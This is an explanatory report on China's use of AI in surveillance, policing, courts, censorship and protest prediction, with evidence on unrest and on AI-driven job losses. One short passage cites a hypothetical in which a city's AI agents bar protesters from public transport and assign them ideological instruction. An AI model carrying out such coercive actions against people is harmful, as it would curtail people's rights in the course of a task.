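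Police in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phone detectors and home visits, and sends officers to investigate anything that looks unusual. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the platform's phone app and had Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The analysis showed what officers had to collect and check, but not the central system behind the app.

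Officers recorded people's height to the centimetre, their blood type and the colour of their car. The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Using too much electricity or a phone registered to someone else could trigger an investigation. Officers also had to look into people whose relatives had got a new phone number.

Little of this needed AI. Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. The system also needed a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. A national version with the same ratio of officials to residents would need nearly 11 million people.

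The system was crude, and it did harm mainly because the authorities were willing to act on its results and detain people on very weak evidence. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it anyway. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to a million people in political education camps.

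Human Rights Watch thinks the Xinjiang platform's basic design resembles police systems elsewhere in China, but the platform may not have been connected to them. When officers looked for someone they could no longer trace, the app let them record that the person "has left Xinjiang". A system with access to other provinces' data would presumably have shown that already.

### Social credit is several systems

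Social credit is a loose set of blacklists, company records and local experiments. The government doesn't give every citizen a single national score that it adjusts for good and bad behaviour, though many foreign accounts say it does. The best-known blacklist is the courts' list of people who haven't obeyed a judgment, typically an order to pay a debt. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.

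Much of China's official social credit system deals with companies, for instance by recording which ones have broken food safety or tax rules. A few cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong, have also given residents points, which mostly earn them small perks. Foreigners often mistake Sesame Credit, a commercial product from Ant Group, for the government's score.

The blacklists can still do real damage. A man who loses his job, defaults on a loan and fails to pay after a court ruling may be unable to take a fast train to look for work in another city. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's view that AI would help the government monitor and assess citizens through social credit, but could turn the system into mass surveillance. For that to happen, the records would have to become much more complete and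 consistent than they are now.

### What AI has added to policing

The AI that spread through Chinese policing in the 2010s performed fixed tasks, such as identifying a person from their face or a car from its number plate. Engineers had to train a system for each type of task. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process requests in ordinary words. An officer can ask one to summarise a long case file or find other crimes committed in a similar way.

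Video models extend this to pictures. They convert images and written descriptions into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a picture and a description that match. Police could then search for things the software was never trained to find. Weber gives the example of searching hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie. He says the newest models make this possible but doesn't cite a case of police doing it.

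Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using language models such as DeepSeek's. Hangzhou said in February, a month after DeepSeek-R1 came out, that it had added the model to its "city brain", a platform that pools data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan county in Gansu, a poor western province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. These announcements show that adoption was quick, but they are weak evidence of heavy use, because DeepSeek was free to download and local officials had good reason to look enthusiastic.

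Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a city brain that tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to rubbish disposal. In 2023 one of its towns commissioned an AI platform, and the technology company Baidu eventually became the supplier. The contract covered illegal parking and street vendors, but also required alarms when crowds gather, so a system bought to keep a town's streets tidy can also warn the district about a protest. Even so, Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is at a fairly early stage of use in city surveillance.

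Official claims about AI's effect are stronger. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji Jing, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell 12.8 percent in 2025. It doesn't compare places that adopted AI with places that didn't, so the fall could have other causes. The article also describes police robots in Wuxi that warn riders without helmets, and models that screen for signs of fraud, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts.

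Fraud is probably one of the better uses of prediction because, unlike protest, it is common, it leaves records, and it lets the police soon learn whether a warning was right.

### Courts and prisons

In 2017 the Party commission that oversees the police and courts assigned Shanghai to build an AI system for criminal cases. iFlyTek, a company that started out in voice recognition, built the system, known as the 206 System, which went into use in 2019. It connects the police, prosecutors and courts. It checks evidence for gaps and assesses whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is.

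Two academics with inside access to the system found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables. These included the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, so an unemployed man could look riskier than an employed one accused of the same crime. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

The Supreme People's Court says AI will only assist and will never make rulings. The design of Shanghai's newer system for prosecutors makes that kind of promise harder to rely on. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to give reasons and send an approval form to a superior. Agreeing takes no extra work, so busy prosecutors will probably agree more often than they would if both choices took the same effort.

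Prosecutors have practical reasons to want such tools. Anhui province reports that its system cuts the time they spend reviewing simple cases, such as theft and dangerous driving, by 50 to 70 percent. In Shenzhen, a system drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases after the judge has decided the main points. Courts in other countries also use AI, and Brazil's have reportedly developed more than 140 AI programs.

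AI is unlikely to change many verdicts in China, because courts already convict almost every defendant. They acquitted 418 people in 2024, from which Ryan and colleagues calculate a conviction rate of 99.7 percent. AI could have more effect on who gets bail and how long people spend in prison.

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023, many of which track each prisoner's location in real time. One in Guangzhou introduced a face-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who seem angry, so that a psychologist can step in. Scientists dispute whether software can read emotions from faces, and a prisoner has no way to contest the reading. Fujian's prison administration says it uses DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports.

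### Automated censorship

AI has gone furthest in censorship, where software now does most of the censoring. In Baidu's system, which is typical, a model estimates the probability that each upload breaks a rule, and the platform then blocks the post, slows its spread or queues it for a human reviewer. The platform uses the reviewers' decisions to train the model further. Users who repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score and face heavier penalties.

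Baidu and Tencent also sell these tools to other companies, so a small website can censor its users without designing its own software. The government writes the rules and companies pay most of the cost, which makes online censorship one of the cheapest parts of the system for the state.

People still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers typically wanted a degree and "political acumen", and the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Reviewers, many of whom are recent graduates, also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could fix them, which helps train software that may replace the reviewers.

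The software is weakest in minority languages. Uyghur and Tibetan speakers are a tiny market, so companies have little reason to build good models for them, and the government is paying for the work instead. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion.

China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and directs local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic tensions. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes three ways AI will help enforce the law. AI can police what people write, learn minority languages from data the state collects, and produce both approved content and intelligence on people under watch.

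Researchers who tested commercial language models find policing weaker than most people assume. The models would write hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. The researchers say the state has made progress on language data, but that this progress hasn't reached commercial models. The test can't show what the police have, and a model that writes hate speech may still be able to detect it in a million posts. But in 2025 employers were still advertising for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan, which also suggests that the software can't yet do the job alone.

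### What inventors and vendors promise

The boldest claims about prediction come from patents. The China Media Project (2026) collected filings from universities, companies and police bodies, most of them since the start of 2025. The table shows some of them.

| Applicant | Data the system would use | What it would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian Police Academy | Cameras, sound sensors, official reports | Crowds that could turn into a protest |
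| Guizhou Normal University | Reports on a person's character and moods, criminal and drug records | People likely to cause an incident |
| Southwestern University of Political Science and Law | Cameras and sensors in offices where citizens meet officials, social media, work and housing records | Petitioners who may cause trouble |
| Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom | Phone locations | Residents' behaviour and social risks |
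| Songshan Laboratory, Henan | Social media, government records, video | "Focus groups", including migrant workers and parolees |

Petitioners are people who ask higher officials to fix a wrong, such as unpaid wages. Under the third patent, a petitioner counts as high risk if they have gone more than a year without steady work, have no social security, or have stayed indoors for a week. A laid-off worker who petitions over severance pay could be classed as high risk just because she hasn't found another steady job after more than a year.

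A patent does not show that a system is in use, and the China Media Project leaves open whether the police will ever fully deploy these systems. Most of their alerts would also be false, because few people plan protests. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are about to organise one. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would also flag about 10,000 other people. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be right, and the police would have to check them all or guess which ones to ignore. The authorities accepted this drawback in Xinjiang, but in Shanghai or Guangzhou it would mean harassing thousands of people who had caused no trouble.

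The Fujian patent and the town contract in Pudong aim to spot crowds that have already begun to form, which is much easier than predicting them.

Vendors also claim that their products can read people's physical and mental states. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera company Tiandy showed a camera that it said could measure the heart rate and blood pressure of six people at once from about ten seconds of video. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that the company claims more than 90 percent accuracy. Tiandy recommends the camera for rooms where suspects wait for interrogation, to warn of medical emergencies and to catch officers who break the rules, for instance by questioning a suspect alone. Other companies offered to assess suspects' mental state and even their "core motivation". The vendors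 mainly promoted their products as a way to save manpower while the police are short of frontline officers.

Some products fall between an advertisement and a working system. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo launched a city platform whose AI agents can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first cities to use it. Weber describes a hypothetical case in which such agents bar protesters from public transport and assign them hours of ideological instruction. In both cities, people still approve the important decisions.

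### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

"Intelligentization" is the official term for building AI into policing and internal security. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, call it "a workaround, not a restructuring". They argue that decades of economic and social change have made China harder to police, and that Xi Jinping has concentrated political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. AI platforms are supposed to let the central authorities see more without reorganising that bureaucracy. They warn that this may create new vulnerabilities even as it removes old ones.

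The system's history mostly supports them. Schwarck wrote in 2017 that reform had turned the Ministry of Public Security into a competent intelligence organisation, but in 2025 Weber still found incompatible systems, even between departments in the same city. Joint platforms do now cover the Beijing and Shanghai regions, which together have about 283 million people, or a fifth of China's population.

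The leadership might not want a full merger. Pei argues that the Party deliberately keeps several rival security agencies so that none of them controls all the information or becomes a threat. If he is right, a layer of AI on top of the existing agencies suits the leaders because it lets them see information from across the agencies while keeping the rivalry.

Weber also expects AI to help the leaders because cameras can show them bad news that officials might hide to win promotion. This seems only half right, because local officials still decide where to put the cameras and which feeds to share, and grid workers write many of the reports. In 2019 a Shanghai news outlet said that Pudong's city brain shared just over 8,000 video channels with the police, a small part of what it had. If county officials leave a protest out of their reports, a model's summary of those reports will leave it out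 too.

AI may also create new problems. Weber worries that officers will come to trust software they don't understand. He also points out that Beijing has long let people blame local officials for their troubles, and that shifting blame this way is less convincing once everyone knows the central government can see what is going on. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, likewise argue against treating AI as an easy solution for authoritarian governments. Pooling data also creates a risk of theft. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what were supposedly the records of a billion people from a Shanghai police database.

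### How many cameras, and how much money?

Weber puts the number of cameras in China at 700 million, or one for every two people. Counts vary widely depending on what they include. In 2017, state television said the Skynet network had 20 million cameras, while market researchers counted well over 100 million nationwide. The larger totals include cameras in shops, offices and car parks, most of which the police can't watch live.

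In 2021 the city brain in Pudong, a district of about 5.7 million people, had access to at least 290,000 cameras, or about one for every 20 residents. Pudong is one of the best-equipped places in China, so the number of cameras nationwide that officials can use from a control room is probably far below 700 million, though nobody outside the government can say what it is.

Central budget figures understate China's spending on public security. MERICS cautions that central targets leave out local budgets, and local governments pay most of China's police. The central government budgeted 258 billion yuan for public security in 2026 and 1.91 trillion for defence, according to INP-WealthPK. The security figure equals about 6 percent of the 4.3 trillion yuan that the centre spent directly in 2025, as reported by the Ministry of Finance (2026).

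If the central government accounts for 14 percent of security spending, as it does of government spending overall, the national total would be about 1.8 trillion yuan, close to the defence budget. This rough estimate includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons, but leaves out what companies spend on censorship and probably much of what cities spend on grid workers and city brains. Raising the residents' pension to the level of the rural living allowance would cost roughly two-fifths of that total.

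## What has surveillance achieved?

Surveillance has probably made unrest in Chinese cities somewhat less common, though the best estimate is imprecise and covers only facial recognition bought before 2020. Winning police contracts also led firms to release more software for at least two or three years. The evidence that AI gives China's leaders a more accurate picture of the country is much weaker, because the state deletes much of what people write.

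### Separating cause from correlation

The most careful study of the first two claims is *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They test for a loop in which police buy AI to suppress unrest, the purchases help AI firms innovate, and the better technology further strengthens the regime. If the loop is strong enough, they argue, an autocracy can keep innovating while becoming very hard to remove or reform.

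They counted unrest using GDELT, a database in which software logs events described in news reports from around the world. It recorded 9,267 episodes in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they matched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. In one from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

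"Unrest" here includes protests, public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. Based on the study's averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests and nearly half were threats.

Police buy AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest. Places with the most police AI therefore tend to have a history of unrest, and simply comparing them with places that have little could wrongly suggest that the AI caused it.

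Beraja and colleagues avoid this problem by using the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can determine whether people gather on a given day, and police budgets don't affect the weather. They took 18 weather measures from 260 stations and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. The most useful ones usually combined local weather with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Weather alone predicted little, so the method mostly captures whether a city joins in when there is already unrest elsewhere.

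They then asked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. In their main estimate, with everything measured in standard deviations:

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI above the average

The effect of the weather is 0.92 in a city with an average amount of police AI, and a quarter less (0.69) in a city one standard deviation above the average.

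### How much less unrest?

*The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a summary from the American think tank CSIS, reports that places which had invested in police facial recognition were less likely to see unrest afterwards. With one standard deviation more police AI, a spell of good protest weather would bring about a quarter fewer extra incidents to a city, for example three instead of four. Total unrest did not fall by that much. In average weather, the same amount of AI made a much smaller difference, about 0.15 fewer events every three months in a typical prefecture that had 2.4. In two of the four versions of the calculation, that smaller difference could easily be chance.

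The main result is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly no effect to a cut of about half, and two of the four estimates are statistically significant only at the weaker of the usual thresholds. The effect was more than twice as large where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, perhaps because nobody can watch thousands of screens and a recording deters people only if someone is likely to identify them from it.

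The weather is close to random, but the purchases are not. A city that buys a lot of police AI may also have more informers or a more ruthless police chief. Beraja and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, so the result doesn't seem to come from better-run or more modern local governments.
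- Past unrest didn't change how a city responded to the weather.
- The result barely moved when they took account of police hiring.
- Local leaders' chances of promotion made no noticeable difference.

These checks rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but not a tougher approach to policing that was introduced with the software and needed no extra officers. The result is good evidence that police AI, or something that closely accompanies it, reduces small, local unrest.

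### Objections to the evidence on unrest

Censorship is the most serious problem. If police who buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news, reported unrest would fall even if actual unrest didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally allowed reports of local unrest during the study period, and that their own counts are very similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also find the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, though the authorities consider some of these more sensitive than others.

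The last reply is the best one, since a censor would presumably work hardest on the most sensitive events. But news reports clearly miss many events. GDELT records about 1,300 a year, most of them demands and threats, while a later count that also uses Chinese social media includes more than 5,000 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025. Some of the difference may be a real increase in dissent. The omissions would bias the result only if events were more likely to be missed where police had bought AI, and nobody outside the Chinese government has the data to check.

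Some of the 28,023 contracts also probably paid for software that officers rarely opened. CSIS points out that agencies that don't spend their full budget risk a smaller one the next year, and that surveillance equipment counts as a responsible way to spend it. But police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs, as one would expect if staff had to read the alerts. If many systems were idle, those in use must have had a larger effect than the average for all systems bought.

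The age of the contract data also matters, because they end in 2019, before police had language models. These models might make surveillance more effective, or they might mainly save paperwork. CSIS expected purchases to have kept growing under the zero-Covid policy, which required the authorities to track almost everyone. Most cities probably have some facial recognition by now, so further purchases may add less than the first ones.

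Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability doesn't rest mainly on AI, at least so far. They see AI as one component of the state's coercive power, a much more modest claim than their paper's title, "AI-tocracy," suggests.

### What police contracts did for AI firms

To study the other half of the loop, Beraja and colleagues tracked how much new software firms registered with the industry ministry before and after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. They call such contracts politically motivated, but infer the motive from the timing.

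Two years after winning a contract, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five were for commercial customers, three or four were for government, and the rest had no clear customer. Before the contract, the winners' output had been growing no faster than other firms'.

Any government contract might help a firm by bringing money and connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contracts still led to about ten more products. When they adjusted for firm and contract size, the gap shrank to about four products and could have been due to chance, although it held up when they used the weather to predict unrest. They think this adjustment goes too far, since a large contract is one of the ways a firm benefits.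 Even so, some of the advantage seems to come simply from police contracts being valuable.

Counting products is a crude measure of innovation, because a visitor counter for shops counts as much as a major advance in video recognition. Beraja and colleagues accept that most of the new products were small inventions. The split between commercial and government software is also rough, because the program that sorted products by customer was right only 72 percent of the time. Exports are a better sign of quality, and firms with police contracts were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. But this result rests on few cases, because the 7,837 firms made only 176 export deals in total.

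### Why police data are useful to a shop

An earlier study by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, argues that working for the police helps a firm sell to shops and offices because it gives the firm access to data. A facial-recognition program learns by comparing huge numbers of images of people who have already been identified. Police have street video from thousands of cameras and can link it to identity records, which a start-up could hardly gather by itself.

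The firm can reuse what it learns. A program trained to match a blurred face in a crowd to an ID photo can also recognise an employee at an office door. The same data can be used in several projects at once without any loss to the police, whereas an engineer can only work on one project at a time. Even if the footage never leaves the police station, the firm may be able to keep the trained model, or at least the know-how behind it. Economists call this an economy of scope, which means that making one product lowers the cost of making another.

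To test this, the three economists separated contracts by how much surveillance the city already had. According to CSIS, firms that won a police contract from a city with above-average surveillance capacity later released about two more commercial products and three more government ones than firms without a government contract. The effect lasted at least three years. The firms also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests that they suddenly had a lot of it. More firms bid for these contracts, and at lower prices, as one would expect if they wanted the data as well as the fee.

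The mechanism is convincing for facial recognition. It probably matters much less for the language models that now dominate AI, which learn mainly from text and need enormous computing power. Street video does little to help a chatbot write code. Police files might help a firm build better software for police or courts, such as a program that drafts arrest reports, but few other customers need such software.

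Police contracts may also have drawn effort away from other fields. Beraja and colleagues raise this possibility, but they studied only the facial-recognition industry, where they found no sign that the contracts hurt firms that didn't win one. In tests from 2020 and 2021, Chinese companies did very well at recognising faces and less well at language. Police demand could have contributed to that pattern, though the studies don't test this.

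### Whether the benefit lasted

Both studies follow firms for only a few years after a contract, mostly before American sanctions. The United States has put several leading Chinese AI firms on its Entity List because police used their technology against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. American suppliers need a licence to sell to listed firms. It added Megvii and SenseTime, two of the best-known facial-recognition companies, in October 2019, just as the contract data end. The work that brought these firms data and revenue therefore also made it harder for them to buy American chips and software.

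China's facial-recognition companies have since done poorly for firms with such a head start. Megvii dropped its plan to list in Shanghai in 2024. SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in 2021 and lost money every year through 2024. It's hard to say how much of this was due to sanctions, because the firms also faced strong competition, cash-strapped local government customers, and a shift of attention and investment towards language models.

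These troubles don't contradict the studies, which measured software rather than profits. But they weaken the idea of a self-reinforcing loop, because a firm that can't raise money or buy good chips is less able to turn police data into new products.

### Do the leaders know more?

Autocrats have trouble finding out what is going on, because officials hide bad news and ordinary people are careful about what they say. Weber expects cameras to help the central government bypass these officials, though he acknowledges that news from Tibet still has to pass through several layers of bureaucracy.

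The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace take the opposite view in their essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). An algorithm learns from the data a society produces, and in China censorship and fear have distorted those data. The algorithm then feeds the distortion back to the leaders in a form that looks objective. If they act on it with more confidence than before, AI could make their mistakes worse.

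The two sides are partly talking about different things. A camera can show that 300 people are standing outside a factory, even if county officials would rather not report it, but not whether the other 5,000 workers agree with them or whether the protesters would go home if the owner paid half of what he owes. To learn that, leaders need people to speak honestly, and surveillance gives people a reason to hide what they think.

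Censors can read a post before they delete it, so the state can still learn from it and could in principle train its systems on it. The state loses more information when people don't write at all. Someone who expects a visit from the police may keep quiet, and officials can't tell from the data whether that person is afraid or content.

The campaign against "lying flat", or young people's refusal to compete for promotions and status, shows how this can go wrong. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security blamed its spread on foreign forces. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* describes how internet users filled the comment sections with mockery, with one video blogger complaining that the foreign forces had failed to pay him. The ministry may not have believed its own story, but the comments were a fairly clear sign of what many young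 people thought of it. The authorities treated them as a problem, and censors removed them.

### The protests of November 2022

On 13 October 2022, banners calling for freedom, elections and the removal of Xi Jinping appeared on a bridge in Beijing. On 24 November, a fire in a tower block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many people believed that Covid lockdowns had contributed to the deaths, and thousands protested in several cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Weber says these are thought to be the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989. The biggest were in Shanghai, which is more than 3,000 kilometres from Ürümqi and has some of the most advanced surveillance in China.

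This counts against any claim that surveillance can prevent mass protest, but less against the findings of Beraja and colleagues, who measured a modest reduction in mostly small events. Facial recognition probably works best against the first dozen people to arrive, who know that the police can easily identify them. Once thousands are on the street, each person's risk is lower, and the police have to decide how much force to use while people film them. Officers can still go through the camera recordings afterwards and find people one at a time.

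The protests are a harder test for Weber's argument about information. The authorities were tracking people's movements more closely than ever, yet the leadership kept the lockdowns going until people protested, then dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. One explanation is that the leaders didn't know how angry people were, because a city under lockdown looks calm on camera when everyone is indoors. Another is that they knew and thought they could hold out. The first explanation supports Farrell, Newman and Wallace. The second means that better information wouldn't have helped, because the leaders had already made up their minds. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

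A less political crowd surprised the authorities two years later. In 2024 students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings, and tens of thousands eventually joined in. Weber notes that officials had monitored the rides with drones and cameras for weeks and were still shocked. Presumably the footage showed them the rides as they happened but didn't help them predict how popular the rides would become.

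### What the protest counts show

The best current source on protest is the *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) from Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy. The monitor has collected cases since June 2022 from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Its issue for the last quarter of 2025, Freedom House's *China*, has the annual totals. The latest figures come from a Taiwanese news report, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳賜山, 2026).

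| Period | Events recorded | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 5,343 | +44% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Freedom House thinks censorship accounts for much of the steep fall in protest that the table shows after the 2025 surge. On 12 February 2026 the internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". From March to June, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were down by an estimated 50 percent compared with the year before the campaign.

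If the monitor missed half of the events it would once have found, the true figure for the second quarter of 2026 would be about 1,700, slightly more than the 1,540 or so recorded a year earlier. That estimate is probably too high, because many protests produce several posts, so the monitor can lose half of the posts and still find well over half of the events. It also has sources besides Douyin. Protest may have fallen somewhat or hardly changed. The drop in the 2026 figures mostly reflects censorship, so it doesn't prove that surveillance is working.

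The rise in 2025 is more informative because it came before this campaign and while police forces were adding language models to their systems. Thousands of small protests took place despite surveillance. Surveillance may still have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been in a weak economy, or kept protesters in different cities from joining forces. Some of the increase could also reflect better data collection.

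Most of these protests are about money and property. In the third quarter of 2026 workers led 44 percent of them, homeowners 27 percent and rural residents 9 percent. More than half of the workers' protests were at building sites, usually over unpaid wages. In October, for example, nine construction workers in Shantou climbed onto the roof of a residential building to demand their pay. Protesters like these want officials to see them, so cameras do little to deter them.

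The authorities seem to learn from some of this. Since 2023, homeowners' complaints have shifted from the developers who built their flats to the companies that manage them, and the government's urban renewal plan for 2026 to 2030 makes regulating those companies a priority. This supports the view that leaders get useful information, but it doesn't show that AI supplied it. Protests by thousands of people outside government offices may have been enough. Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that news about local unrest helps the central government find out what local officials are hiding. If so, the February campaign may have made it harder for Beijing, as well as the public, to find out which counties are badly run.

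Cameras and complaint records are not much help with protests that start from a single shocking event. Freedom House has counted at least 30 protests since 2024 in which hundreds of people or more turned out over harm to a child, an animal or another vulnerable victim. In June 2026 residents of Chongqing, which has some of China's most ambitious AI targets, gathered outside the home of a man accused of torturing and killing cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which brought out more people, and the protest lasted until a crackdown on the fourth morning. On the evening the protest began, hundreds of people in another district marched on a government office with the body of a teenage boy. He had drowned in a reservoir, and fishery officers at the scene had failed to rescue him in time.

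## How is China responding to job losses from AI?

Chinese officials now treat AI as a threat to jobs, which few seem to have done at the start of 2024. They have responded mainly with training, risk assessments and limits on dismissal, and have offered almost no new money to people who lose their jobs. Nobody knows how many people have lost jobs to AI, because official statistics don't separate it from the other reasons Chinese companies are hiring less.

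### What the job figures can and can't show

*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) puts youth unemployment at 18.9 percent in August 2025 and 16.9 percent in March 2026. The August figure was a record for the current series, which excludes students and so isn't comparable with the series the government suspended in 2023. The fall since August is weak evidence of improvement, because the rate usually jumps in summer, when graduates start looking for work.

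Overall urban unemployment averaged only 5.2 percent in 2025, according to Li Lei's *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). Young people are having much more trouble than everyone else, which could happen if AI were taking over junior office work, but also happens when companies stop hiring because sales are weak. Youth unemployment was also above 20 percent in mid-2023, before many Chinese companies were using chatbots, so AI can't be the main explanation for the overall problem, though it could be making it worse.

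The government also reports the number of new urban jobs, which came to 10.52 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). This measure is the number of people starting work minus retirements and deaths, but not layoffs, so it could stay high even if many people lost good jobs and found worse ones.

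Studies of particular occupations provide more direct evidence. Stanford researchers have suggested that the experience of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI may be an early sign of wider displacement, but their data are American. PwC's *AI时代劳动力市场的双轨发展趋势* (2026) draws on more than a billion job adverts from six continents, including some from mainland China. In 22 percent of advertised jobs, AI takes over the basic work and leaves people with the specialised part. In 52 percent, it takes over the harder part, so more people could do the job with less expertise, which may push down pay. However, adverts only describe what employers want from new recruits, so they can't be used to identify which workers have been let go.

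*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026), by the Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, reviews research on AI and inequality, including work on China. Li and Wang conclude that AI's effect on inequality depends partly on whether companies adopt the technology, and that researchers need to measure adoption better. They also call for more research on how AI affects young and junior workers, the group most people are worried about.

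China may be less exposed to job losses from AI than richer countries for now, because more of its workers do jobs that require them to be physically present. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates their share at 72 percent, compared with 47 percent in the United States. This protection lasts only as long as robots remain worse than people at such work.

The working-age population is also shrinking, and some factories can't find enough staff. The head of a robotics company in Zhejiang says that clothing factories constantly have to replace people who retire or leave, according to 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), an analysis from the Beijing News. A robot that fills a vacancy on a sewing line doesn't displace a worker. But these vacancies are of little help to graduates, whose numbers reached a record in 2026, because most of them didn't study for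 factory work.

Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a state labour institute, told the same newspaper that AI so far mostly replaces tasks rather than whole jobs, and that companies may also adjust by freezing recruitment. Counts of dismissals don't include the graduates who never get an interview because of a hiring freeze, and those graduates have no way of knowing why.

The newspaper contrasts two people whose employers did hand their work to AI. Ms Guo, in Guangdong, checked machine-translated subtitles for short dramas until her company gave the checking to AI as well. She negotiated a month to look for another job while still working. Yuchen, who had nearly ten years' experience in customer service at the online retailer JD.com, now trains the software that answers customers. JD.com says it has helped thousands of its customer service staff move into new or upgraded roles, which a small subtitling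 company may not have to offer.

### How officials became worried

Sheehan suggests in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that officials weren't worried before because they probably assumed AI would work out like earlier economic change. Chinese GDP per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people ended up much better off even though workplaces changed constantly. Officials probably made this assumption despite the harm that state-firm layoffs in the 1990s had done to older workers in the north-east.

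A dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan helped change their minds. In 2024, while Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service there, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, though most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps. A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't seriously hurt, and the argument about drivers' livelihoods became one of the top topics on Chinese social media.

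Several people who advise on AI policy independently told Sheehan that the episode made officials take job losses seriously. He thinks their reaction was out of proportion to what happened. One person told him that drivers had also organised a kind of strike, hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. Sheehan found no record of this, and it may be only a rumour. If true, it would help explain the reaction, because the Party worries far more about workers organising than complaining.

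The authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and its expansion into other cities for several months, according to Scanlon. State media changed their tone more slowly. Xinhua, the state news agency, had once compared opponents of self-driving cars to people who smash knitting machines. ChinaTalk reports that official outlets later began to describe fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to address.

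Sheehan's own surveys show the same shift. He asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy to rank seven risks from AI over the next decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. The sample is tiny and Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but the change is large, and official documents moved in the same direction over the same two years.

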